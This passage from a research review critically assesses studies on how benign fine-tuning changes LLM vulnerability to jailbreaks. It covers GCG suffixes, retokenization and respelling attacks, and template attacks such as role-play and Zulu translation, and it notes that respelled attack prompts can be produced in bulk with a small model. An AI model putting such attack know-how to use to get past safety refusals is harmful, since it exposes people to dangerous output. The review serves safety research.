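| Alpaca | 16.3% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 17.5% |
| Engineering | 15.0% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 17.0% |
| Legal | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 18.8% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 17.8% |
| Harmful data (two datasets) | 35.0–56.3% | 50.0–70.0% | 42.5–58.8% | 57.0–62.3% |

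Pandey and colleagues conclude that specialised data, such as the legal and cybersecurity sets, makes the model more vulnerable, but the evidence for this is very weak. The largest rise after harmless training was 5 points, when legal training raised the number of GCG successes from 11 to 15 out of 80 requests. The unpaired 95% interval for that rise runs from about −6 to 16 points. Successes rose by three on copyright requests (song lyrics, for example) and by two on manipulation, and fell by one on cybercrime. On Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B, which they tested only with PEZ, no harmless dataset raised success by more than 1.2 points.

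They also ran an attack that adjusts the model's numerical inputs directly instead of choosing real tokens, and repeated it every 50 training steps. Its success rate started at 62.5%. For the Alpaca model, it then moved between 61% and 71% with no clear trend. It once dropped almost 9 points between neighbouring checkpoints, so a 5-point change is weak evidence of a real effect.

This is also weak evidence that harmless fine-tuning leaves models robust. The original model answered 17.0% of plain requests but only 13.8% of requests with a GCG string attached. The two sets of requests differ, but an attack that works no better than asking plainly is a poor test of robustness. The fine-tuning was also mild, since Pandey and colleagues stopped each run once the training loss reached a set value. It raised the answer rate on plain requests by less than one percentage point, far less than in the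 Alpaca runs by Cao and colleagues on the same Llama model. A test with such mild training can't show how well attacks work once fine-tuning has substantially weakened refusal.

### Which features of the data predict the damage?

Pandey and colleagues looked for properties of the training data that correlate with attack success. Attack success was higher for datasets with longer answers (rank correlation 0.71) and for those with more toxic prompts and answers (about 0.70 for each). It was lower for datasets whose answers had a more varied vocabulary (−0.71).

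The p-values for these correlations are around 0.001, which is consistent with a sample of 18 (three attacks on each of six fine-tuned models). But there are only six datasets, and three attacks on the same model aren't independent tests of its training data. With six data points, a correlation of 0.71 would have a p-value above 0.1.

Two of the six datasets are deliberately harmful, with toxic prompts and long answers, and fine-tuning on them did nearly all the damage. Any feature that separates them from the other four will therefore look like a good predictor, but it may not help anyone choose between harmless datasets. Across three of the harmless datasets, attack success falls as the average answer length rises from 45 tokens (legal) to 56 (Alpaca) to 65 (engineering), although the differences in attack success are tiny.

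Mediation analysis is a method for investigating how a feature has its effect. It splits the total effect into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate variable, and a direct part, which doesn't. Here, that variable is how far the model's activations moved between checkpoints.

| Effect on attack success | Indirect | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 0.82 (p = 0.005) | 0.06 (p = 0.92) | 0.88 (p = 0.047) |
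| Toxic answers | 0.10 (p < 0.001) | 0.84 (p = 0.59) | 0.94 (p = 0.039) |

The second row's p-value of 0.59 means the data are quite compatible with no direct effect of toxic answers, although Pandey and colleagues read the row as showing one. The first row is statistically stronger, but they did not vary toxicity while holding the rest of the data fixed. The harmful datasets changed the activations more and also made the model easier to attack, which would produce an apparent indirect effect even if toxicity itself did nothing. The analysis gives little guidance about harmless data, because the toxicity of such data is close to zero.

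### Does the training objective matter?

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with five other ways to adapt a model, using LoRA with the same settings for all six.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a comparison of that kind to the SFT loss:

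L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ log σ(log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x))

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, λ sets the weight of the comparison, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours y⁺ more strongly. KL-regularised training penalises the model for moving away from its original output probabilities. Conditional fine-tuning puts a "safe" or "unsafe" tag before each prompt. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half the training prompts, in the hope that the model will associate such behaviour with being asked for it.

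The attacks were five fixed templates that tell the model to start with a cheerful agreement, play an unrestricted character (two templates), write an encyclopedia article, or translate the request into Zulu before responding. The table shows average success on Llama-3.1-8B across all templates and training budgets.

| Training data | SFT | Lowest of the other five | Highest of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
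| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 8.5% | 6.8% (ORPO) | 11.5% (KL) |
| Engineering questions | 11.9% | 10.8% (conditional) | 12.4% (inoculation) |
| Legal reasoning | 12.3% | 11.8% (inoculation) | 12.3% (DPO, conditional) |
| Cybersecurity | 12.4% | 11.2% (inoculation) | 11.8% (conditional) |

SFT ranks second best on maths and at or near the bottom in the other three domains. Most of these differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are 1 to 2 points per figure. The only difference involving SFT where the intervals don't overlap is on maths, where SFT did better than KL-regularised training. That doesn't fit the paper's statement that SFT and DPO are consistently more vulnerable across domains.

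The ranking seems to depend on how long training lasts. In the maths runs, Vennemeyer and colleagues found little difference between objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, attack success had risen fastest for SFT, and was lowest for ORPO. If SFT starts low, its average over training budgets can stay low despite the late rise, so the plots and the table can both be right. After 800,000 tokens, the rates were still low, at 8.7% for ORPO and 9.3% for inoculation prompting.

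ORPO's result may also be partly due to its data. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed across objectives, but they include unsafe answers among the rejected ones for ORPO and DPO, which plain SFT doesn't use. ORPO therefore includes safety training that SFT lacks. DPO includes it too but did much worse than ORPO in the long maths runs, so the extra data can't fully explain ORPO's result.

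### Refusals that come from fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse in the first place. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, compared models trained this way with models trained by preference optimization, the family of methods that includes DPO. They attacked both groups with GCG, searching for 20-token strings to append to 25 AdvBench requests. They scored each string by how much it raised the rate of harmful answers.

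After 100 search steps, the strings had raised that rate by at least 40 points on most of the fine-tuned models, but had not raised it on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, which had undergone preference optimization. Meade and colleagues had trained one of the fine-tuned models, a Llama-2 base model, on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. This made it almost as safe as the preference-trained models on plain harmful requests, and safer on average than Starling, but did not make it resistant to the attack, which succeeded within the first few steps.

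The released models differ in far more than the training method. For example, human attackers had extensively tested some of the preference-trained ones. The cleanest comparison is between two small models (1.3 billion parameters) that Meade and colleagues trained on the same data, one with SFT and one with DPO. Both were about equally easy to attack. Meade and colleagues suspect that the DPO model was too small or had too little data. That is possible, but they still have no controlled result in favour of preference optimization.

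Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, made a similar comparison with an attack much closer to respelling. They scrambled the letters and capitals of each request 100 times and kept the most harmful answer. Success rose from 68% to 100% on an SFT version of the Zephyr model and from 38% to 85% on a version with further DPO training. The SFT version was easier to attack, but scrambling raised success more on the DPO version (by 47 points, against 32), partly because the SFT version could not go above 100%. Another table gives 73% and 34% for what appears to be the same attack, so the exact figures are unreliable.

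Neither study tests what happens when someone fine-tunes a model that already refuses harmful requests. The SFT models in both started as base models with little or no safety training, so SFT was adding refusals. If a company fine-tunes Llama-2-7B-Chat on customer-service transcripts, it starts with refusals that came partly from preference optimization, and the comparison of alignment methods can't show how much of that protection would survive.

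### What carries over to tokenization attacks?

Refusal of plain requests is poor evidence that a model will resist any of these attacks, whether or not they involve tokenization. Of the tokenization findings, this one carries over best to other attacks. Llama after news training and the model trained on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers both looked reasonably safe on ordinary requests but did badly under a suitable attack. The LoRA control on OLMo-2 showed the same pattern with retokenized requests.

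The small rises found by Pandey and colleagues aren't evidence against the ten-point rise on OLMo-2, because their strings barely worked on the original model and their harmless training barely affected refusal. The ranking of training objectives doesn't transfer to tokenization attacks. It comes from tests with templates that leave every word of the request in its normal form, and earlier results showed that resistance to one kind of alteration can be a poor guide to resistance to another.

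The style experiments are the strongest evidence here that harmless fine-tuning itself makes an attack more effective. The effect depends mostly on meaning, and models recover much of the meaning of retokenized text. A model trained on lists might therefore become more willing to answer a harmful request for a list under either tokenization. But the experiments don't suggest a larger increase under the unusual tokenization, which looks less like the training data.

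Misspelled requests could be different, because real customer messages often contain typos. Fine-tuning on helpful answers to these messages would teach a model to comply with text that resembles a respelling attack. The increase in the attack's success might be modest, because shared wording without shared meaning had a smaller effect in the list experiment. None of these studies tested this by fine-tuning a model on misspelled prompts.

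## Why might training on ordinary text weaken refusal of altered text?

No experiment isolates the cause of the rise from 40% to 50% on OLMo-2-7B. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning slightly weakens refusal in general, and that this shows up first on altered requests because the model was already close to answering them. Other possible causes are gaps in what canonical training specifies, unfamiliar answers in the training data, the small scale of safety training, and an improved ability to read odd tokens. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

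### A small loss that shows only on altered requests

Suppose each request has a margin that measures how firmly the model refuses it, and the model complies when the margin is below zero. Let the margins for each kind of request follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean margin for one kind is *m*, the model complies with a share Φ(−*m*) of those requests, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

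| | Mean margin | Answered | Answered after every margin drops by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 4 | 0.003% | 0.009% |
| Altered requests | 0.25 | 40% | 50% |

The numbers in this illustration were picked to give 40% and 50%, not fitted to measured margins. Every request loses the same amount of margin, but a tester would see a 10-point rise on altered requests and no rise on plain ones, because the drop changes the outcome only for requests whose margin was between 0 and 0.25. About 10% of the altered requests fall in that range, compared with about one in 18,000 of the plain ones.

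A similar effect appears in real data on a different attack. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 2,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA. They tested it on AdvBench requests with and without an adversarial suffix.

| Unsafe answers | Plain requests | With added string |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 11.2% |
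| After Alpaca | 13.5% | 47.3% |
| After Alpaca, answers rewritten by the model | 3.9% | 13.9% |

Ordinary Alpaca training raises the rate of unsafe answers by 13 points on plain requests and 36 on attacked ones, so amplification is 23 points. If we convert the rates to margins with the same bell curves, the mean margin falls by about 1.8 on plain requests and 1.2 on attacked ones. The figure for plain requests could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.8, because the starting rate is based on a single unsafe answer. Even so, there is no sign that attacked requests lost more margin than plain ones.

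Measuring how often OLMo-2-7B answers plain requests after training on Alpaca would supply the missing rate and test this idea. In the toy model, plain requests reach a 1% success rate only after a drop of about 1.7, and by then 92% of altered requests succeed. If the Alpaca model answered many plain requests, a uniform drop of this kind couldn't explain why only 50% of altered requests succeeded. It quite possibly does answer many, since Cao and colleagues found weaker refusal of plain requests after all 21 of their LoRA runs on Alpaca. The toy model's figures also depend on the shape of its bell curves, and nobody has measured how margins are distributed.

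One measurement by Wolf and colleagues could reveal a loss specific to retokenized text. For each model, they fitted a new refusal probe to activations on canonically tokenized text, then applied it to other tokenizations.

| Probe accuracy | One or two splits | Random retokenization | Found by search on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.987 | 0.812 | 0.397 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.825 | 0.429 |

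The probe is about equally accurate on both models. If fine-tuning had mainly damaged the refusal signal under odd tokenizations, its accuracy should be lower in the second row. Reusing the searched sequences favours the fine-tuned model, but the random sequences don't introduce this bias.

This test could easily miss a general loss. If fine-tuning moves all harmful requests closer to harmless ones, a newly fitted probe's boundary will fall in the narrower gap. Applying the original model's probe to the fine-tuned model would avoid the problem, but Wolf and colleagues don't report that result for ordinary fine-tuning.

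### Behaviour that canonical training leaves open

Wolf and colleagues prove a result, their Proposition 2, about what happens when a model trains on retokenized prompts and canonical answers. Let Z be the prompt's text, *t* the token sequence that represents it, and X the answer's text. The average loss splits into three parts:

loss = H(X | Z) + E[KL(μ(· | Z) ‖ P(· | t))] + E[−log P(canonical tokens of X | X, t)]

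The first part, H, is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the prompt's text is known. The second part uses the KL divergence to compare the true distribution of answers, μ, with the model's distribution, P. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The third part is a penalty for spreading probability over unusual tokenizations of the answer. For a perfect model, the second and third parts are zero, which leaves H, the same minimum as in canonical training.

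The proof works because the choice of tokenization depends only on the prompt's text, so it adds no information about the answer. The best possible answers are therefore the same for every tokenization of a prompt, and in principle a model can treat them all alike without performing any worse.

Training only on canonical tokenizations does not force a model to respond the same way to other tokenizations of the same text. For example, a prompt might ask the model to call a coin toss, with "heads" and "tails" equally common among the training answers. The lowest possible loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If the model gives "heads" a 90% chance under an unusual tokenization of the prompt, its loss there is ½(−ln 0.9) + ½(−ln 0.1) = 1.204. Canonical training does not correct the extra 0.511 because it never uses that token sequence.

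This explains how refusal under odd tokenizations could drift without affecting the training loss, but not why it would drift towards compliance. It also gives no reason for altered and plain requests to be affected differently in the Alpaca run. The Alpaca data contained no harmful requests, so refusal of plain requests could drift too.

The distinction matters more when the training data include refusals of plain requests, since these maintain refusal of plain requests without constraining how the model responds to other tokenizations. The LoRA control and the self-distilled model were both trained on such data and kept refusing plain requests. Yet attack success rose in the LoRA control and fell in the self-distilled model, roughly as one would expect if nothing in training constrained those responses.

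Wolf and colleagues also tested this more directly by repeating the Alpaca training with the same kind of answers but retokenized prompts. Attack success was 50.0% after training on canonical prompts, 41.0% when the training prompts had 1.3 times their canonical number of tokens, and 33.0% at 3.1 times. The 17-point difference between the first and last figures has a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 27 points. The training data still contained no harmful requests or refusals, so the model can't have learned from it to refuse retokenized requests.

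This is good evidence that the prompt's tokenization during fine-tuning affects later vulnerability, but it shows less clearly that canonical prompts cause the rise. The 33.0% is below the original model's 40.0%, so retokenized prompts may add some protection, which could offset a general loss of refusal. Each figure also comes from a single training run. The proposition doesn't cover respelled requests, because a misspelling changes the text itself.

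### Forgetting through unfamiliar answers

A model can lose old abilities when it trains on a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Yang, Pang and colleagues argue that this happens because the dataset's answers differ from those the model would write itself. To test this, they showed Llama-2-7B-Chat each dataset answer, asked it to write its own version, and fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers.

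In the Alpaca results above, rewriting cut the rise in unsafe answers under attack from 36 points to less than 3. The runs with and without rewriting used the same dataset and nearly the same settings, so this is cleaner evidence than the comparison between the Alpaca and self-distilled versions of OLMo-2. Rewriting helped less on the maths dataset GSM8K, where it lowered the rate of unsafe answers under attack from 45.2% to 34.4%.

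The scoring may exaggerate the benefit, though. Yang, Pang and colleagues looked for set phrases to decide whether an answer was safe. A model trained on its own writing is likely to keep its stock refusal phrases, while one trained on Alpaca's answers might refuse in other words or give a useless answer, and either would count as unsafe.

Why would unfamiliar answers cause forgetting? Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's answers on the new task, using the KL divergence

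KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / p(y))

where p₀ is the original model's probability for answer *y* and p is the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the original model splits its probability 90–10 between two acceptable answers. If fine-tuning changes the split to 85–15, the divergence is 0.01, but if it changes it to 50–50, the divergence is 0.37. Both models may score equally well on the task.

This divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across their language-model experiments and 96% in a small image-classification task. Supervised fine-tuning usually caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. But in the image task, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than RL when the labels were chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible. That suggests the answers used in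 training matter more than the training method. Their language tests covered general abilities such as answering questions and writing code, not refusal.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) complicate this account in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and measured the average drop in score on others, including two safety datasets. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a larger model's answers to general-knowledge questions, it gained 11.1 points on that task and lost an average of 38.5 points on the others. With RL, it gained 14.6 points and lost almost nothing on the others.

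Yet training on the original model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting. The models forgot much less when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence and forgetting weren't always linked.

The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Their standard rate was ten times the one Wolf and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, and lowering it to match reduced forgetting. They also kept only correct answers, which shifts the data away from what the model would normally write.

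Training a model on its own answers can still make it less safe if someone chooses the prompts for that purpose. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) used a search to find harmless prompts that would push a model towards unsafe outputs. Repeated training on the model's own answers to these prompts made it progressively less safe, while randomly generated harmless prompts had not done so in early trials.

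OLMo-2 did not become more vulnerable after self-distillation, which fits the forgetting explanation. But its training data also included refusals, and practice at refusing could have protected it just as well as familiar wording. Forgetting alone does not predict that refusal would weaken more for altered requests than for plain ones. It does when combined with the margin model, since a small loss of refusal would show up first where refusal was already weak.

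### Is safety training too narrow?

Geh and colleagues attribute the original weakness to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. They argue that pretraining is extensive enough for what a model learns about a text's meaning to spread to many of its tokenizations. Safety training uses comparatively little data, so they think its effect may stay centred on the canonical tokenization. They suggest that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining.

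In a test of whether meaning spreads across tokenizations, three models answered 15 multiple-choice questions, with 128 random tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell gradually with distance and didn't collapse as soon as the tokenization changed.

This could explain why the attack works, but it doesn't explain well why the attack succeeds more often after fine-tuning on Alpaca. That fine-tuning is also a small adjustment on canonically tokenized text. If the effects of small adjustments stay close to the canonical tokenization, harmless fine-tuning should weaken refusal more on plain requests than on retokenized ones. Explaining the increase would require a further assumption, for instance that what little refusal carries over to other tokenizations is unusually easy to disturb.

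Zheng and colleagues also provide direct evidence that a modest amount of post-training can change behaviour under odd tokenizations. They tested models at successive stages of training on ordinary instructions tokenized one character at a time. The pretrained models wrote garbled text such as "haviin gauests", and at most 32% of their words appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

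They then fine-tuned a Llama base model with 1 billion parameters and changed one feature of the training at a time.

| Fine-tuning data | Share of common words in answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions and answers in a chat template | 79% |
| Same data, no template between instruction and answer | 7% |
| Template kept, but answers split in two in place of instructions and answers | 18% |

The model needed both a real instruction and a marker showing where its answer began. Zheng and colleagues conjectured that models process odd tokenizations as misspellings. If so, a pretrained model that continues the text in the same style will reproduce the apparent mistakes, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently whatever the prompt looks like.

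Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this. The base model correctly repeated retokenized words almost as often as the chat model (90.8% against 92.0%). But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a retokenized word, both models performed close to chance.

Fluent answering carries over to unusual tokenizations much better than refusal does, although supervised fine-tuning can teach both. The amount of data can't fully explain the difference. It may also arise because fluency applies to every prompt, while refusal depends on recognizing the harmful ones, but nobody has tested this.

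### Could better reading make attacks more useful?

An attack succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse and then gives a usable answer:

P(unsafe answer) = P(no refusal) × P(usable answer, given no refusal)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model fails to refuse 60% of retokenized requests and gives a usable answer to two-thirds of those. The success rate is 40%. If fine-tuning raises the usable share to five-sixths without changing refusal, the success rate rises to 50%. The rise on OLMo-2-7B could therefore have happened without any loss of refusal.

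OLMo-2-7B had room to improve on retokenized text. Zheng and colleagues found that it kept 73% of its performance across 20 ordinary benchmarks under random retokenization, compared with 88% for Llama-3.1-8B and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Wolf and colleagues provide some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on canonical text makes a model worse at reading unusual tokens. They measured sensitivity, which is how much retokenizing a prompt changes the log probability of a fixed continuation. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the median sensitivity on new instructions by 49%, though it made no difference on computer code.

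A model can become more stable without becoming easier to attack. Consistency training, which teaches a model to behave on retokenized prompts as it already does on canonical ones, cut sensitivity by 73% and made the attack fail nearly every time. A model that interprets a harmful request more accurately can also be better at identifying it as harmful. To tell these possibilities apart, a tester would need to count refusals and useless answers separately before and after fine-tuning, because a single rate of "unsafe" answers doesn't distinguish between them.

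### Fine-tuning may move the weak spots

Wolf and colleagues also used harmless sentences to track which single token splits most affect a model's predictions. They compared successive training stages of the OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 model families. In all three, most of the change in which splits matter came between the base model and the supervised fine-tuning stage, and later stages mostly kept the new pattern. OLMo-3 retained about 10% of the base model's pattern, while the other two retained 30% to 44%.

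The overall size of the effects stayed the same in OLMo-2, rose in OLMo-3 and fell in Tulu-3. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to move a model's sensitive points without reliably creating more of them. If the same is true of refusal, further fine-tuning could change which requests get past a model even if the total number hardly changes, and old attack sequences would miss some of the new weak points.

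These results are only weak evidence about the Alpaca run, however. Turning a base model into a chat model changes it much more than fine-tuning a finished chat model on everyday instructions does, and token splits may affect the probability of a harmless continuation very differently from how they affect refusal.

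## Does the effect grow with model size, training or attack volume?

Aswal and Jaiswal fine-tuned the models that write the attack prompts, not the model under attack. So when they write that the weakness to respelled prompts "scales through simple supervised fine-tuning", they are not reporting that more fine-tuning makes a model easier to attack.

Nobody has yet measured whether the effect of harmless fine-tuning on tokenization attacks grows with model size, amount of training or number of attempts. There is some evidence on how model size affects the ability to read altered text, and more on how the amount of training affects refusal of plain requests.

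### Producing attack prompts in bulk

Aswal and Jaiswal wrote their original prompts largely by hand. To automate this, they trained three copies of Llama-3-8B, one for each rewriting stage. The three copies rewrote 521 AdvBench requests, and an unmodified Llama-3-8B responded to the rewritten prompts at temperature 0.5. The attack succeeded 46% of the time, with a relevance score of 94%. The original prompts had succeeded 63% of the time on the same model, though with different requests. Part of the gap may come from the last stage, which sometimes garbled the sensitive words too badly.

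An attacker needs only a few hundred examples and a small open model to produce respelled prompts. The experiment doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning weakens the model it is applied to, because nobody attacked the three fine-tuned copies. Aswal and Jaiswal retrained the attacked model only once, to repair it.

### More attempts at each request

Attackers can easily try again after a refusal when prompts take little compute to produce. The search by Wolf and colleagues, which samples eight tokenizations in each of 100 rounds, jailbroke OLMo-2-7B on 40.0% of requests. A single random retokenization succeeded on 22.8%, so two would also reach about 40% if attempts were independent.

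Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that fails once will usually fail again. Aswal and Jaiswal had each model answer each prompt at six temperatures, and scored every answer 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failure. The standard deviation between prompts averaged 0.37, while the standard deviation between answers to the same prompt averaged only 0.14. Altering the request each time might help an attacker more than repeating it, but Aswal and Jaiswal didn't test that.

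The number of attempts also changes how large the effect of fine-tuning looks. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 2%, and attempts are independent.

| Attempts per request | Before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24.1 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 |

The same damage from fine-tuning looks trivial with one attempt and severe with 50, but hardly matters with 500 because by then the original model also gives unsafe answers. On OLMo-2-7B the single-attempt rates are already high, so extra attempts would probably narrow the gap between the original model and the one trained on Alpaca. Wolf and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request but report only the average. The share of requests with at least one unsafe answer in eight would show whether the gap narrows, and calculating it would need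 no new model runs.

### Do larger models read altered text better?

On ordinary tasks they mostly do, although some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) added simulated typing mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key or dropping a letter, to test questions in up to 12 languages. The table shows how much of its original score each chat model lost with about one typo for every ten words.

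| Share of score lost | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

As a share of the starting score, the loss shrinks with model size for Gemma and OLMo but not for Qwen. In percentage points, the trend disappears even for Gemma, whose three models lose roughly 2.4, 2.9 and 2.3 points. The larger Gemma models lose a smaller share mainly because they start from higher scores. Percentage points can also mislead, because a small model that already scores close to chance has few points to lose.

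The same study compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points to typos as the pretrained ones.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of retokenization in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They fed the models GSM8K maths problems one character per token, without changing the text.

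| GSM8K accuracy | Normal tokens | One character per token | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9% | 86.4% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6% | 91.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |

Here the larger models do lose fewer points, except for a small reversal between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Most of the improvement comes below 4 billion parameters. Model family also matters a good deal, since Qwen3-4B lost slightly less than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 17 times its size.

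### Why might better reading not bring better refusal?

None of those tests used harmful requests. A model that reads altered text better can also give an attacker more usable answers. Suppose a small model fails to refuse 60% of altered requests but understands only a third of those well enough to answer, so the attack succeeds 20% of the time. A larger model might refuse more often, failing to refuse only 45%, but give usable answers to 90% of those, so the attack would succeed about 40% of the time.

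Capable commercial models can show this combination. Aswal and Jaiswal also tested Nano Banana Pro, Google's recent image generator based on Gemini 3 Pro. Mixing Hindi into harmful image requests and respelling words raised the success rate under both of their templates, and the images stayed relevant to the requests. Google doesn't publish the model's size, so this isn't evidence of a trend with size.

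Being better at reading altered text could also help a model refuse harmful requests. Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every character of a maths problem and found that Qwen3-30B often wrote out a clean version before solving it. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 66% when they told it to remove the junk characters first. If a model rewrote a harmful request this way, its output would contain the request in ordinary words and tokens, the form that safety training covers. It might then refuse, but Zhuo and colleagues tested only maths and programming problems.

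### Can three models show a trend with size?

Wolf and colleagues attacked three untuned chat models of different sizes, and some of their results look like a trend.

| Attack success | Llama-3.2-3B | gemma-3-4b | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retokenization search, greedy | 32.0% | 38.5% | 40.0% |
| Retokenization search, sampled | 39.4% | 37.2% | 45.8% |
| Charmer (character changes), greedy | 48.0% | 8.5% | 50.0% |
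| BEAST (added nonsense string), greedy | 41.0% | 46.5% | 65.5% |

With greedy decoding, the retokenization search and BEAST both succeed more often on larger models, but chance alone would put three models in that order one time in six. For the retokenization search, the success rate is 8 points higher on the largest model than on the smallest, with a 95% interval of about −1 to 17 points. For BEAST, the difference is 24.5 points, but under both attacks the two smaller models swap places when answers are sampled instead of decoded greedily. Under Charmer, the middle-sized model is by far the hardest to attack.

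These three models come from different companies and differ in tokenizer, pretraining data and safety training, any of which could explain a difference that looks like an effect of size. More data on the same models wouldn't solve that problem. The figures also don't measure the effect of fine-tuning. Wolf and colleagues ran the Alpaca test only on OLMo-2-7B, so there is no before-and-after comparison at any other size.

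A proper test of the effect of model size would fine-tune several sizes from one family on the same data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, did this with Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, using versions of Dolly with answers written by people or by other models. They tested the fine-tuned models on harmful questions, both plain and combined with jailbreak prompts, but not on respelled or retokenized ones.

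On plain requests, the increase in harmfulness after fine-tuning has no simple relationship with model size. Orgad and colleagues tested models from 8B to 32B, and all became more harmful after training on Dolly. The 32B model scored slightly worse than the 14B one. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, compared two sizes from each of three model families, using 1,000 harmless examples translated into eight other languages and three random seeds per language.

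After training, Gemma-3-1B complied with many more harmful requests in English, often twice as many as before. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed when trained and tested in English, but the larger model was not as stable in Portuguese. When trained and tested in that language, it complied with four times as many harmful requests as the original model did. Both Llama models became more compliant in English. The smallest Qwen model mostly became less compliant, perhaps because training had damaged it, since it also gave fewer proper answers to harmless requests.

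### Does more fine-tuning do more damage?

No published study appears to vary the length, learning rate or dataset size of harmless fine-tuning and then test the models on respelled or retokenized requests.

On OLMo-2-7B, the retokenization search's success increased most for the two models that were apparently trained longest. But those runs also differ from the others in data and method, and the length of the Alpaca run is uncertain, so the comparison doesn't establish that longer training caused the increase.

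For plain requests, the learning rate has the clearest effect. The table gives results from Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch. Batch size is the number of examples used for each update.

| Harmful answers after training | Batch of 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

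Raising the learning rate 2.5-fold roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers at every batch size. Smaller batches also led to more harmful answers, possibly because they mean more updates per epoch. A batch size of 16 gives eight times as many updates as a batch size of 128.

Extra epochs did not make things worse, so the number of updates is not all that matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of requests after one epoch, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. For Llama-2 the figures were 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%. Most of the damage seems to happen early. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, a few hundred examples accounted for most of the rise. Hawkins and colleagues compared one epoch of training with three and found the safety effects strongest after one.

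*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports something similar for multilingual jailbreaks. Jailbreak success rose by similar amounts whether training lasted one epoch or five, and no learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0002 made the models safer overall. However, the training was meant to prevent jailbreaks, so it represents ordinary task data poorly.

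The effect of dataset size is harder to interpret. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 training examples from Dolly and then declined as the dataset grew. But the study selected unusual examples that were especially damaging. A larger selection probably included milder ones, so the decline doesn't mean that adding more ordinary data protects a model.

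## Can fine-tuning be done so that it preserves or repairs refusal?

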